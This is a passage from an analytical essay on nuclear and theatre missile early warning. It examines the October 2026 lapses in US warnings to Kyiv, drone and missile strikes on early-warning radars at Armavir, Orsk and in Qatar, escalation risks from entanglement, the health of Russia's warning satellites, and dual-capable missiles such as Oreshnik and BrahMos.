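The United States made this kind of warning permanent. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed uses the term "assured" warning for the preference for speed over certainty in theatre warning. It lists four ground stations, in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan, which receive data straight from the satellites and can pass warnings directly to nearby forces. A station that detects a launch opens a telephone conference, and a central missile warning centre then works out whether the event is real. The centre's staff point out to users any information they know to be false, and also give them a "worst case".

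Giving users the worst case makes sense when they respond by taking shelter. That practice would be dangerous in nuclear warning, which uses the same satellites but sends its data through a separate network.

SBIRS suits both jobs. According to CSIS, an American think tank, its satellites can scan a wide area while watching a small one for short-range launches. In Gulf Times' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches*, the analyst William Alberque says the American network can detect anything from a Scud to an intercontinental missile within seconds. American officials now also use infrared satellite data for questions unrelated to missiles. The War Zone's *U.S. infrared early warning satellites help investigate Ukrainian dam destruction* (2023) reports that they consulted it to find out what had destroyed a Ukrainian dam.

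### How launch warnings reach Kyiv

Ukraine has no launch-detection satellites. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April 2025 that it could not see Russian launches itself and relied on partners to report a launch and its direction, according to UNIAN's *Украина не могла бы видеть запуск Россией баллистики без помощи США*. Ukrainian radars detect a missile only once it has risen above their horizon. The partners' data go to the air force's central command post, where officers check them before the sirens sound, according to air force spokesman Yuriy Ihnat in NV's *Allies gave no warning on 11 PM Kyiv ballistic strike* (2026).

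Each step uses up part of a very short flight time. Russian Iskander missiles take a few minutes to reach their targets. Russia also fires S-300 and S-400 air-defence missiles at ground targets. These can reach Kyiv in one or two minutes under some conditions, the aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse says in UA.News' *Dolintse explained why Ukraine did not receive a warning*.

European governments cannot yet replace the American data. Hoffmann (2026), in *U.S. Space-Based Ballistic Missile Early Warning and Ukraine*, expects no European substitute before the 2030s. France and Germany are developing one, called JEWEL. According to the air-defence expert Valerii Romanenko in The Counteroffensive's *Why this U.S. intel cutoff was different*, a European satellite can for now report a launch only while it is passing over the site, so Russia can time its attacks for the gaps between passes.

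### The dispute of October 2026

The United States openly suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025 to push it into negotiations. In October 2026, American officials threatened to do so again unless Ukraine stopped attacking Russian energy sites. Then, shortly after 10 p.m. on 12 October, five Russian missiles hit Kyiv before the sirens sounded (Rushton 2026, *As Russian missiles slip through Kyiv's air defenses without warning*). Zelensky said the next day that Ukraine's partners had given no early warning. Asked whether the United States had stopped sharing intelligence, President Donald Trump replied, "No, we haven't."

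Zelensky was describing a single strike, whereas Trump was describing a policy, so Trump's denial did not establish what had happened. More lapses followed. The table combines accounts from Rushton, UA.News, NV and CBS News' *U.S. may have withheld warnings to Ukraine of Russian strikes*.

| Ballistic missile strike | Warning from partners |
|---|---|
| 12 October, shortly after 10 p.m. | None |
| 13 October, evening | None |
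| 14 October, about 3 a.m. | Apparently working |
| 18 October, about 11 p.m. | None |
| 19 October, about 3 a.m. | Received |

American officials gave differing explanations. They told Ukrainian commanders that bad weather had kept them from seeing the launch on 12 October. On 19 October Secretary of State Marco Rubio mentioned a software problem in Ukraine's warning system some days earlier, which US European Command was studying. He did not know what had gone wrong the night before, according to Babel's *The US Secretary of State says there may have been problems*. Bad weather would mean that the satellites never detected the launch, while a software fault could mean that they detected it but the warning was not delivered. The lapses may have had different causes.

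The weather explanation is plausible for at least one night. Hoffmann told Rushton that dense, unusually high cloud can interfere with infrared detection. Dolintse says a missile may become visible only when it leaves the clouds, above ten kilometres. The type of missile may matter too. Zelensky's adviser Serhii Beskrestnov pointed out that partners had missed S-400 launches before. But Channel 24's *Тиша перед ударом* ("Silence before the strike") reports that another expert, Kostiantyn Kryvolap, doubts that weather would hide every launch in three waves of attacks under different conditions.

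The suspicion that the United States deliberately withheld warnings rests mainly on timing. The lapses followed an American threat, and on two nights the warnings failed for the first attack and worked for the next. Switching the warnings off and on again would produce that pattern, but so would a fault that engineers fixed after the first strike. Dolintse told The Counteroffensive that highly reliable military systems fail perhaps once in a million times, and that several had failed at once, including the satellite internet service Starlink. His comparison assumes the failures were separate and accidental, but Ukrainian defence ministry sources told CBS News that SpaceX had deliberately restricted its military terminals. The restriction makes political pressure more plausible, but it is only weak evidence that the missile warnings were withheld.

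The lapses are well established, but later events did not show whether they were deliberate. On 18 October Zelensky said of the warnings, "Now it works" (Hourani (2026), in *US resumes intel sharing on Russian missile launches with Ukraine, Zelensky says*), but they failed again hours later. On 20 October, in Oslo, he confirmed that they were working (Ivanyshyn (2026), in *Zelensky confirms ballistic missile early warning systems operational after skipped alerts*). He later said that the United States had fully restored the warnings and linked this to his meeting in Oslo with the American envoy Steve Witkoff, according to Khaama Press' *Zelensky Says US Restores Russian Missile Warnings for Ukraine*. A senior Pentagon official denied any change of policy.

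Records that could settle the matter may exist. UA.News' Russian-language explainer *Как работают системы раннего предупреждения о ракетах* (2026) lists what an investigator would need to know: when the sensors registered the launch, when somebody produced a warning, and whether it reached the Ukrainian military in time. Under the 2011 instruction, American theatre warning stations must immediately report any outage they expect to last more than two minutes, and its cause. If a similar rule covers the data for Ukraine, American officers should have a log of what failed and when.

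The lapses also made silence less reassuring. In the invented Bayes example, half an hour without an alarm lowered the wartime probability of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. If the officer now thinks there is a 10% chance that the data feed is down, the same silence lowers the probability only to about 1 in 900,000, which is about eleven times as high as with a feed he fully trusted.

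### Why reliance grows once fighting starts

War increases the number of launches that crews have to assess. Iraq fired 88 Scuds in about six weeks, while Russia fired more than 39 ballistic missiles and more than 120 drones in one night in October 2026. Software has to pick out the launches from the fires and explosions around them, but people can still do much of the judging. In 1991, false alarms became less frequent after the first eight days, and the Pentagon thinks better human judgment or changed procedures may explain it. A large volume of launches is therefore a good reason to automate detection but a weaker one to automate decisions. Hersman and colleagues warn that more information can leave leaders paralysed or biased.

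The shortage of time is a stronger reason. Crews had about six minutes in the Gulf, and Ihnat put the margin in Kyiv on 19 October at roughly one minute. An alert that leaves people a minute to act has to go out before anyone can examine it closely. The Patriot crews took over the firing decision during the war, which suggests six minutes was enough for a human to decide, but their experience is a poor guide to what a crew could do with one minute.

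Air defences also depend on alerts. The United States has recently been supplying Ukraine with 12 Patriot interceptors a month, according to The Counteroffensive, while Russia can fire 30 to 40 ballistic missiles in a night. Without early warning, Patriot crews waste more interceptors. Firefighters need warning too, because Russia sometimes hits the same place twice. One unit head said getting off a roof or out of a building can take three or four minutes, so even a working alert may come too late.

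Ihnat's account suggests that this dependence has limits. When no partner warning came at 11 p.m. on 18 October, the air force issued an alert from its own information. He gave the same margin of about a minute for both strikes that night. He also said that Ukraine's own radars and electronic-warfare networks can monitor launches, which is hard to reconcile with Zelensky's statement in 2025. Relying on an alert to take shelter is also very different from relying on one to retaliate. People lose some sleep over a false siren, and a government can tolerate many of them.

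Another suggested reason is that war cuts off the other ways leaders learn what an opponent intends. The evidence from Ukraine is mixed. Diplomatic contacts continued throughout the October dispute, and American envoys dealt with both sides, but the talks were a poor guide to what would happen next. Trump announced on 11 October that Russia and Ukraine had agreed to stop attacking each other's energy sites. Russia never confirmed the deal, and its strikes began soon afterwards. In this case war made statements of intent harder to believe, which also leaves a government more dependent on its sensors.

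Higher alert can make people quicker to act on a warning, and the rules for releasing theatre reports may be looser in wartime. US Space Command issued five false alarms between 25 and 30 December 1990, before the fighting began. Three of them came from real missiles that Iraq was test-firing, much as the Russian alarm of 1995 came from a real rocket. But the evidence from these wars concerns conventional forces. Neither Iraq nor Ukraine had nuclear weapons, so no leader had to decide whether to fire nuclear missiles before a Scud or an Iskander landed. The effect of higher alert in a war between nuclear powers is therefore an inference from how people behaved when much less was at stake.

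### Whether constant use makes warning safer

Experience from these wars may also make false alarms less dangerous. Petrov distrusted his satellites partly because they were new. Crews who have tracked missiles through years of war know better what an ordinary launch looks like and where their sensors fail. The Gulf War provides some direct evidence, since false alarms declined and engineers fixed the Patriot radar within days. Fewer false alarms in regional wars would also mean fewer errors that could spread into the strategic warning system.

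But crews learn only if they find out when they were wrong. On 18 January 1991 a Patriot battery got credit for a first successful interception, although Iraq had fired nothing at the area. The Pentagon later found only one record from the time in which the missile reports were correctly described as an error. The House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* found little evidence that Patriots had hit more than a few Scuds, despite official claims of success. If crews believe unsupported claims of success, more practice can make them more confident without making them more accurate.

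Theatre crews also practise a different job from the one that matters most in a nuclear crisis. They learn to send an alert quickly and cancel it if it is wrong, but a president cannot recall nuclear missiles after firing them. The improvement in 1991 took about a week, and leaders of two nuclear powers at war might face their most serious alarm before their crews had that long to learn.

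## Strikes on early-warning radars: Russia in 2024 and Qatar in 2026

The radars that back up launch-detection satellites are much easier to reach than the satellites themselves. A typical early-warning radar is a fixed building 30 metres high or more. Encasing it in concrete would block the radio waves it has to send and receive, and even modest damage to its antenna can disable it for a long time. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian station built to detect an American nuclear attack. In 2026 Iran hit a large American-made warning radar in Qatar.

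### The drone attacks on Armavir and Orsk

The station at Armavir, in southern Russia, has two Voronezh-DM radars, one facing south-west and the other south-east. It opened in 2009 to replace Soviet-era radars in Ukraine, whose data Russia had stopped taking the year before (Liang, *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, 2024). The station at Orsk, near Kazakhstan, has one Voronezh-M radar covering the Middle East and western China.

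Drones hit Armavir on the night of 22 May 2024. Satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the radars, and photographs from the ground showed severe damage to both buildings, according to The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024). Pavel Podvig, who runs a blog on Russian nuclear forces, also thinks the attack damaged both radars. In his August post, *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (2026), he writes that he does not know whether they have worked since. His general status page, *Early warning*, still lists them as operational, but the August post is the better guide because it addresses the attack directly.

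Four days later a drone reached Orsk. Rubryka's *Ukraine's intelligence launches record attack on Russian radar from over 1,800km away* cites a Ukrainian intelligence source as saying that it had flown more than 1,800 kilometres, a record for such a drone. Satellite images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar.

Another unnamed intelligence source told Reuters that the two stations monitored Ukrainian forces in the south of the country. This explanation is weak because the curve of the Earth hides low-flying objects from a distant radar. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, concluded that Armavir could cover only a small part of the war zone, mainly Kherson, Crimea and the approaches to the peninsula. It could probably detect ATACMS there, the short-range ballistic missiles that the United States had recently supplied. Disabling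 the station might have helped these missiles get past Russian air defences, but they were already getting through with little trouble. Responsible Statecraft's *Droning Russia's nuke radars is the dumbest thing Ukraine can do* argues that the missiles, which stay below about 40 kilometres, fly too low for the radars to detect reliably. Orsk is so far from Ukraine that Acton saw no direct military benefit in attacking it.

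Losing Armavir would reduce Russia's warning time. Responsible Statecraft describes an American Trident missile fired at Moscow from a submarine in the Indian Ocean, on a fairly low path that takes 18 to 19 minutes. Armavir would detect it about six minutes after launch. Without Armavir, the radars near Moscow would detect it after eight or nine minutes and need another minute or two of tracking before they could issue an alert. Russian leaders would have six or seven minutes to decide.

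In the fault-tree model by Barrett and colleagues, if explaining an alarm takes three and a half minutes on average, about 8% of alarms are still unexplained after nine minutes and about 16% after six and a half. By that estimate, losing Armavir, and with it two or three minutes of warning, would double the share of alarms that leaders have to judge without an explanation. The doubling applies only to missiles from the south, and the model's timings come from American crews.

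Russia's public response was limited to statements. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, was the first official to acknowledge the attack on Armavir, and speculated that the United States had known about it or even directed it. On 3 June Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused the United States of failing to restrain Ukraine, although Washington had complained to Kyiv. An American official told the Washington Post that damage to the radars could harm strategic stability between Russia and the United States, and that the two stations had played no part in Russia's war.

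### The radar in Qatar

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had "completely destroyed" an AN/FPS-132 radar in Qatar. The Express Tribune's *Iran claims it destroyed US missile tracking radar in Qatar* (2026) reported the claim, as did *IRGC Claims Destruction of U.S. AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar* (2026), published that day. Ynet also dated the damage to that Saturday. Other reports put the strike in March, including an April article in The Aviationist (2026). The later date probably comes from the satellite image that revealed the damage, which was taken on 3 March. The strike almost certainly took place on 28 February, although the image cannot rule out another hit between those dates.

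The Guards exaggerated the result. *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck* (Beaule, Charalambous and Inal, 2026) reports that Sam Lair, an analyst at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, identified debris from the radar's north-eastern face and water from firefighting. Photographs that Al Jazeera published in April showed burnt components and wiring. According to Defence Security Asia, they also showed collapsed outer sections, but the structure was still standing. The Guards said they had used a missile, but Ynet reports that it was more likely a drone. The Israeli military analyst Ron Ben-Yishai said that the radar still partly worked and that crews were repairing it with American parts. Neither Qatar nor the United States has said publicly how well it works now.

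Qatar owns the radar, which it bought from the United States in a 2013 deal reportedly worth $1.1 billion. It is less clear who operates it. Ynet says the US Space Force does, while The Aviationist says Qataris and Americans probably work there together. The radar's three faces together cover 360 degrees out to 5,000 kilometres. The damaged face points towards Iran. If each face covers an equal share, losing that one completely would leave a 120-degree gap that includes most of Iran, where the missiles were coming from.

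The practical loss was smaller, because the United States and its allies also had satellites, ships and other radars. Ynet reports that the damage shortened the warning time for missiles fired at Israel and Jordan, but radars on American destroyers in the Gulf made up for it. The interceptor batteries protecting Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had less time to detect and shoot down incoming missiles. Nobody has published how many minutes of warning were lost.

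The strike was part of a campaign in which Iran and its allies hit at least ten radar sites, by Beaule and colleagues' count, including some in Jordan, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. They also noticed that the share of missiles and drones getting through the Emirates' defences rose from about 5% to 25% on 10 March. Radar damage is a weak explanation for the rise, because the visible damage to two of the Emirates' radars dated from the first day of the war, ten days before the rise. The Emirates then stopped publishing complete figures, so it is impossible to tell whether the rise lasted.

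Iran's motive is easier to understand than Ukraine's, because Iran's missiles were more likely to reach their targets if the defenders detected them late. The radar was so a useful target in a conventional war, even though the United States has the same model at home, in Britain and in Greenland to warn of nuclear attack.

### How damage to a sensor could lead to nuclear use

Acton calls such strikes "incidental attacks". One side hits a system to weaken the enemy's conventional operations and also damages the enemy's nuclear command or warning, because the system serves both. The worry dates back at least to 1991, when Barry Posen published *Inadvertent Escalation*, which the Atlantic Council (2021) counts among the most important works on the subject. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, gives several reasons why the danger is growing. Conventional, cyber and anti-satellite weapons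 can reach more of these systems, and more of the systems serve both purposes. The United States has fewer spares because it cut costs after the Cold War. American, Russian and Chinese war plans all provide for attacks on the other side's command and warning systems.

Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, describe how such an attack could lead to nuclear use. One route is the fear of being disarmed. China and Russia have long worried that the United States could destroy their nuclear forces in a first strike. They now worry that it could do so with conventional weapons and use missile defences to intercept any surviving missiles. An ordinary American campaign could feed this fear. The United States might bomb a Russian warning radar because the radar also tracks American satellites. It might hunt for attack submarines in a way that looks like a hunt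 for submarines carrying nuclear missiles, or hit a nuclear weapon it had mistaken for a conventional one.

Russia might respond by dispersing its mobile missiles, putting bombers on alert or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It might mean these steps as protection, but Washington could take them for preparations to attack. In extreme circumstances, Russia might fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping. Specialists call this pressure crisis instability. It is worse if a state plans to launch on warning, because losing its sensors could also leave it unable to fire before its missiles are destroyed. Acton therefore worries about China's move towards that posture.

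The United States has less reason to fear losing its whole arsenal, but it could misread an attack on its sensors. If Russia attacked American warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past the defences in Europe, Washington might wrongly conclude that Russia was preparing a small nuclear strike on the American homeland, because the same satellites support the defence against such a strike. Acton and colleagues call this "misinterpreted warning". It can happen even if the satellites have detected no missile, because the attack on them causes the false belief.

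Washington could also feel pressure to strike an enemy's nuclear forces early, even if it believed the enemy would rather keep the war conventional. American strategy includes damage limitation, which means destroying as many of the enemy's nuclear weapons as possible before they can be fired and trying to intercept the rest. Finding mobile missiles takes very good sensors and communications. If the enemy is destroying those systems one after another, the president may have to strike soon or give up the option for the rest of the war. Acton and colleagues call the time in which such an attack could still work the "damage-limitation window".

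Striking a country's radars could also be more dangerous if it had already lost its warning satellites. According to Russia Matters' *Entanglement*, the loss of Russia's warning satellites might lead Moscow to begin the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles. Under standard procedures, the launch itself would probably wait until radars confirmed an attack or were destroyed. If so, bombing a radar at that point could meet the last condition for launch.

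These scenarios are hypothetical, and the strikes at Armavir and in Qatar only partly test them. Armavir comes closest to the scenario in which a country fears being disarmed. Ukraine, which attacked the radar, had no nuclear weapons, so the danger was that Moscow would believe Washington had chosen the target. Acton did not believe it had, but he thought senior Russian officials must at least be wondering. The Qatar strike fits the scenario even less well. Iran had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear power backed its attack, so American officials had no reason to expect a nuclear strike to follow.

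A damaged radar should also be less alarming the more often conventional fighting damages radars. In the invented war used earlier, the chance of a nuclear attack in any half hour is 1 in 100,000. The example also assumes that an enemy about to launch one would first hit a radar 90% of the time. If conventional fighting damages a radar in only one half hour in a million, a damaged radar means a 90% chance that a nuclear attack is under way. If it does so in one half hour in a thousand, or about every three weeks, the chance is about 1%. By making such strikes more common, Ukraine and Iran may have made the next one less alarming. But a government whose radars the enemy hits every few weeks is also losing the means to check other alarms.

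### What Russia and the United States have threatened

Russia and the United States have both declared that they might respond to an attack on their warning systems with nuclear weapons. Russia's 2020 doctrine, quoted by The War Zone, allows for nuclear use after an attack on "critical governmental or military sites", the "disruption of which would undermine nuclear forces response actions". The revised doctrine of November 2024 kept this condition and added that Russia would treat aggression by a non-nuclear state that a nuclear state joins or supports as a joint attack by both. If that text had been in force six months earlier, Moscow could have used it to hold Washington responsible for the strike on Armavir.

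The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances". These could include major non-nuclear attacks on American or allied "nuclear forces, their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". According to Acton, the Biden administration neither repeated this threat nor ruled it out.

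The Russian text applies only if the damage undermines Russia's ability to retaliate. Acton wrote that the doctrine covered exactly what had happened at Armavir, but on a strict reading it probably did not, because, by his own assessment, Russia's other sensors kept most of the system working. The American text explicitly includes warning systems, but its wording is nuclear forces and "their" warning. It would apply to the radar in Qatar only if that radar helped to warn of a nuclear attack on the United States or its nuclear-armed allies, which no public source establishes.

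A government may publish such a threat to discourage attacks. It is hard to know how many attacks these threats have prevented, but Russia's did not stop Ukraine from hitting Armavir. Acton called the American threat disproportionate and thought opponents might dismiss it as a bluff. He also thought Russia was unlikely to use nuclear weapons in response to the drone attacks. He found it more plausible that Moscow would step up its nuclear threats or raise the alert level of its forces to deter further strikes. A higher alert level would also be dangerous, because crews may be quicker to act on a false alarm.

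### Why Russia's opponents need it to trust its warning system

Acton argues that the entire world should want Russia's nuclear warning system to be reliable and Russia to have confidence in it, even though an enemy's blindness can seem like an advantage in war. If Russia fears that a surprise attack could succeed, it has a reason to launch its missiles at the first sign of one. If that sign is false, the missiles will hit countries that had no intention of attacking.

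As in the earlier example with two sensors, a working radar that detects no missiles can all but prove that another sensor's alarm is false. If a drone destroys the radar, officers lose that check. The War Zone similarly reported that the loss of overlapping coverage at Armavir could make it harder for Russia to identify false alarms. A working Russian radar therefore protects American cities too, because it can show Moscow that no missiles are coming.

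A reliable warning system is not enough if leaders do not trust it. Acton expected the drone attacks to do little harm to the Russian system's performance, but he asked why Russia would assume that the attacks were over. A government that expects to lose more radars soon may raise its alert level while its warning system still works.

Losing its warning system could also make a country less likely to start a nuclear war by mistake, because it could no longer fire on a false warning. It would have to wait until warheads exploded, when there would be no doubt about the attack. China relied on this kind of retaliation for decades. But China built its forces and procedures around waiting, and a state that loses its sensors in the middle of a war has no time to do that. Damage is also likely to be partial. If Russia lost some of its radars, it could still receive false alarms but would have fewer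 ways to disprove them.

According to Responsible Statecraft, the United States could have helped solve this problem 30 years ago by lending Russia infrared detectors and electronics for its satellites, parts that Russian engineers could not have copied. The Clinton administration largely ignored the proposal. Under more recent proposals, governments would promise not to attack each other's warning systems.

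### The state of Russia's warning satellites

Russia's early-warning satellites matter more when its radars are damaged, but nobody outside the Russian military can be sure how many of the satellites work. Russia has launched six of its current type, Tundra, and plans a constellation of ten. Four were working in January 2024. By March 2025 three were, according to *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system* (2025), another of Podvig's posts.

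At the end of 2025, Podvig wrote in *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025) that perhaps only one Tundra satellite was still working. He had looked at how many times a day each satellite orbited the Earth. Satellites of the previous generation detected missiles against the dark background of space, which required a precise viewing angle, so a working one had to make regular small corrections to keep its number of daily orbits steady. Several Tundra satellites had stopped making such corrections.

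Podvig partly withdrew the conclusion within days, in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026). Tundra satellites can apparently detect missiles against the Earth's surface, so they do not need such exact orbits. Two other observers, Jonathan McDowell and Scott Tilley, had noticed that the highest points of four satellites' orbits had stayed roughly in place. All four had begun drifting west at about the same time, in September 2025, which looked more like a planned move than four separate failures. Tilley also picked up normal radio signals from them. Podvig found this fairly convincing, though he still thought the orbits did not look healthy. He expected the satellites' status to become clear within months, but as of early December 2026 his *Blog archive* listed no later post on them. Anywhere from one to four of the satellites could be working.

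The status page estimates that four satellites can watch all the likely launch areas continuously, but that reliable detection would probably take all ten. Responsible Statecraft describes a more limited system, which watches only the American missile fields, does not do so around the clock, and cannot detect submarine launches elsewhere. If this is right, the satellites could not have replaced the damaged Armavir radar in detecting a missile launched from the Indian Ocean.

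### Did redundancy make the strikes harmless?

Both the United States and Russia had other sensors to fall back on. The status page lists working radars at ten sites in Russia, including Armavir and Orsk, and at one in Belarus, as well as a large radar near Moscow. Russia has also coped with bigger gaps. Podvig's archive records that it had lost all its warning satellites by February 2015 and did not launch the first of the new ones until November. Podvig does not think losing satellites is necessarily cause for alarm, because Russia depends on them less than the United States does. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, said that losing one of the smaller American radars in the Gulf would leave the defenders only "partially blinded". Neither the strike on Armavir nor the one in Qatar led to the use of nuclear weapons.

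This is a good argument that neither strike brought the world close to nuclear war, but it applies less well to a larger campaign. The eleven sites face different ways, so one radar can't simply replace another, and Responsible Statecraft's example suggests that losing one can shorten the warning of an attack from its direction by minutes. Several sensors can also be out of action at the same time. If Armavir was still not working at the end of 2025 and Russia had only one working satellite, Russia had less to fall back on than it did on the day of the drone attack. Spare sensors protect well against breakdowns, which happen more or less at random, but less well against an enemy who chooses what to hit next, as the ten radar sites in the Middle East show.

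The fact that neither strike led to nuclear use is, by itself, weak evidence that the risk was low. If both strikes had the same chance of leading to nuclear use, that chance could have been as high as 78% and still be consistent with the outcome at the 95% confidence level. The true figure was surely far lower, because the damage was limited and neither Ukraine nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Both conditions might be absent in a war between the United States and Russia or China.

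Ukraine appears not to have attacked Russia's warning radars since May 2024, as Podvig's August 2026 post lists no later attack. American objections and the small military benefit may partly explain this. But Ukraine has attacked other parts of Russia's military command. In June 2026 it hit a satellite communication centre at Dubna, near Moscow, twice in eight days. According to the Kyiv Independent, President Zelensky said that Ukraine had struck four such centres and was preparing to attack more. Ukraine also struck a communication hub of the Russian General Staff south of Moscow, according to Nasha Niva's *AFU struck the Russian army's Space Communication Center near Moscow* (2026). Russia does not disclose whether any of these sites also carry orders to its nuclear forces, so Ukraine may not know whether it is attacking part of Russia's nuclear command.

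## Missiles that may carry either kind of warhead: Oreshnik in 2024, India and Pakistan in 2025

Even an undamaged warning system cannot detect whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. This matters most with dual-capable missiles, which can carry either. Russia fired one, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024. In May 2025 India fired cruise missiles at air bases in Pakistan, and a Pakistani government adviser later said that Pakistan's armed forces had only seconds to judge whether one of them was nuclear.

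### What a warning report contains

The 2011 American instruction on missile warning sets out what crews report about a launch in a regional war. Their first voice message gives the country the launch came from, whether there was one missile or several and, if the local command wants them, the areas at risk. Data messages add the expected time and place of impact. The format that Hayes quotes has no entry for the warhead.

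Crews also try to identify the type of missile, which is hard. Russia launches Oreshnik, Iskander and S-400 missiles from the same test range, Kapustin Yar, and their heat traces look similar. Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force spokesman, said in May 2026 that the flash of a launch is visible at once but the type of missile is not immediately clear, according to Litnarovych's *How Ukraine Spots Russian Oreshnik Launches From Kapustin Yar*. To tell whether it is an Oreshnik, his colleagues need other information, such as signs that Russia has been preparing one.

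Knowing a missile's type shows whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional only if that type has a single role. War on the Rocks points out that the American and British navies draw their Trident missiles from a common pool, so the heat of the motor cannot show which country fired. It doesn't show the size of the warhead either.

Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, defines a false positive as a state mistaking a conventional weapon for a nuclear one, and a false negative as the reverse. He also separates mistakes made before launch from those made during flight. Nearly all the debate has been about missiles in flight, but he thinks mistakes before launch are probably more dangerous, because they can last for weeks and leave a government time to act on them.

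### The first Oreshnik strike

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired an Oreshnik missile from Kapustin Yar at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, about 800 kilometres away. It released six warheads in what may have been the first combat use of a multiple-warhead missile, according to CSIS. Ukrainian officials at first called it an intercontinental missile. The Pentagon said it was an intermediate-range missile based on the design of the RS-26 Rubezh, an intercontinental missile.

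Nobody has published the American sensor data, but the way the satellites work suggests what crews would have seen. Within about a minute, a large, hot plume would have appeared over a known Russian test range. The missile's heading would soon have shown that it was not going to the United States, since the shortest path there runs north-west towards the Arctic. Ruling out a target elsewhere in Europe would have taken longer. The Oreshnik has a range of some 5,000 kilometres, and Russian state media give its flight time as 12 minutes to Warsaw and 20 to London or Paris. A computer could work out that the missile would land near Dnipro only once the engines had stopped.

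Russia also probably fired the missile on an unusually steep path. The flight reportedly took 15 minutes, and Lewis told Reuters that this was long enough to cover about 1,500 kilometres on a normal trajectory. An object that rises and falls freely for a time t reaches a height of about gt²/8, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 15 minutes, that is nearly 1,000 kilometres. The real peak was probably somewhat lower, because the formula ignores the engine burn and the weakening of gravity with height. The path requiring the least energy to reach Dnipro would have peaked at about 200 kilometres.

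None of this would have revealed what kind of warheads the missile carried. The US Department of Defense (2024) said after the strike that the missile had carried a conventional warhead but that Russia could fit it with others. Videos of this strike and of two later ones, in January and May 2026, show no explosive flashes. Podvig told RFE/RL that the projectiles were probably just heavy objects that do damage by hitting the ground at great speed. He and another analyst, Konrad Muzyka, think Russia fires the missile mainly to send a message. If they are right, much of that message is that the missile could have carried nuclear warheads.

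### What the notice to Washington changed

Russia told the United States about the launch beforehand. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said an automated warning went out 30 minutes earlier through the centre that exchanges such messages with Washington (TASS, *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*). The Pentagon said only that it had received notice "briefly before the launch". When a reporter asked whether the message was meant to show that this was not a nuclear attack, the Pentagon spokeswoman replied that it had come through nuclear risk reduction channels but did not describe its contents (US Department of Defense, *Deputy Pentagon Press Secretary Sabrina Singh Holds a Press Briefing*). So it is not publicly known whether Russia said anything about the warhead.

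Russia did not have to give notice, because a 1988 agreement on advance warning of launches does not cover intermediate-range missiles. Peskov first said the message was sent by an automatic system. Two days later, in TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*, he called it a responsible move. Other governments can rely more on an automatic message than on one that Russia chooses to send.

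The United States probably knew about the strike before this message arrived. The American embassy in Kyiv had closed the day before because of the risk of air attack, and the Pentagon had been briefing Ukraine for days about a possible attack, according to Janes. Podvig thinks Russia may also give notice much earlier than it admits, since the 1988 agreement requires 24 hours' notice and Russia would not want anyone to mistake an Oreshnik for an intercontinental missile.

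Bayes' rule shows how much a notice should change the odds that a missile is nuclear. Suppose, with invented figures, that Russia would announce 90% of its conventional launches of this kind but only 30% of its nuclear ones. A notice then divides the odds by three, for example from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,000. But if Russia would announce nuclear launches just as often, to disguise them, a notice would not change the odds.

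The same habit makes a launch without notice more alarming. With these figures, Russia would leave 10% of conventional launches and 70% of nuclear ones unannounced, so a lack of notice raises the odds that a missile is nuclear sevenfold, to about 1 in 140. After the January 2026 strike, Podvig thought Russia had given notice, but Dmitry Stefanovich, another specialist on Russian missiles, thought it was unclear, according to The War Zone's *Russia's Oreshnik Intermediate-Range Ballistic Missile Used In Large-Scale Attack On Ukraine*. Such uncertainty would be dangerous for a warning crew.

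A side that gives notice of a strike also gives up surprise. In June 2026 Ukrainian media reported that Russia had told the United States of a possible Oreshnik strike between 11 and 14 June, and that Washington had passed this on to Kyiv, according to Radio Svoboda, RFE/RL's Russian-language service. The report rests on an unnamed source. If it is right, Russia gave up surprise to avoid a misunderstanding with a nuclear power. A notice that covers four days would help a warning crew less than one that gives the hour.

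The Pentagon saw no change in Russia's nuclear posture after the first strike and did not change its own. It is hard to attribute this to the notice, because Russia also fired only one missile, at a country without nuclear weapons, and the strike was expected.

### A missile over Rawalpindi

India and Pakistan had no such message in May 2025. India began striking targets in Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May. India's targets included 11 military installations, according to The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025). One was the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, the city where the Pakistani army and the organisation that looks after the country's nuclear weapons have their headquarters.

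Some weeks later, Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif, said in a television interview that a BrahMos, a supersonic Indian cruise missile, had hit Nur Khan. He said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to determine whether this was nuclear war. According to the fuller account in Northeast Herald's *Pakistan had 30-45 seconds to respond*, he added that the whole world could have ended up in a nuclear war if Pakistan had misjudged the strike and acted on that mistake.

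The number of seconds is believable because a low-flying missile stays below a ground radar's horizon until it is close. The radar can first detect it at roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. If the radar is assumed to be at 30 metres and the missile at 15 metres, that distance is about 38 kilometres, which the missile covers in about 38 seconds at three times the speed of sound. A missile flying higher, or a radar on an aircraft, would give more time.

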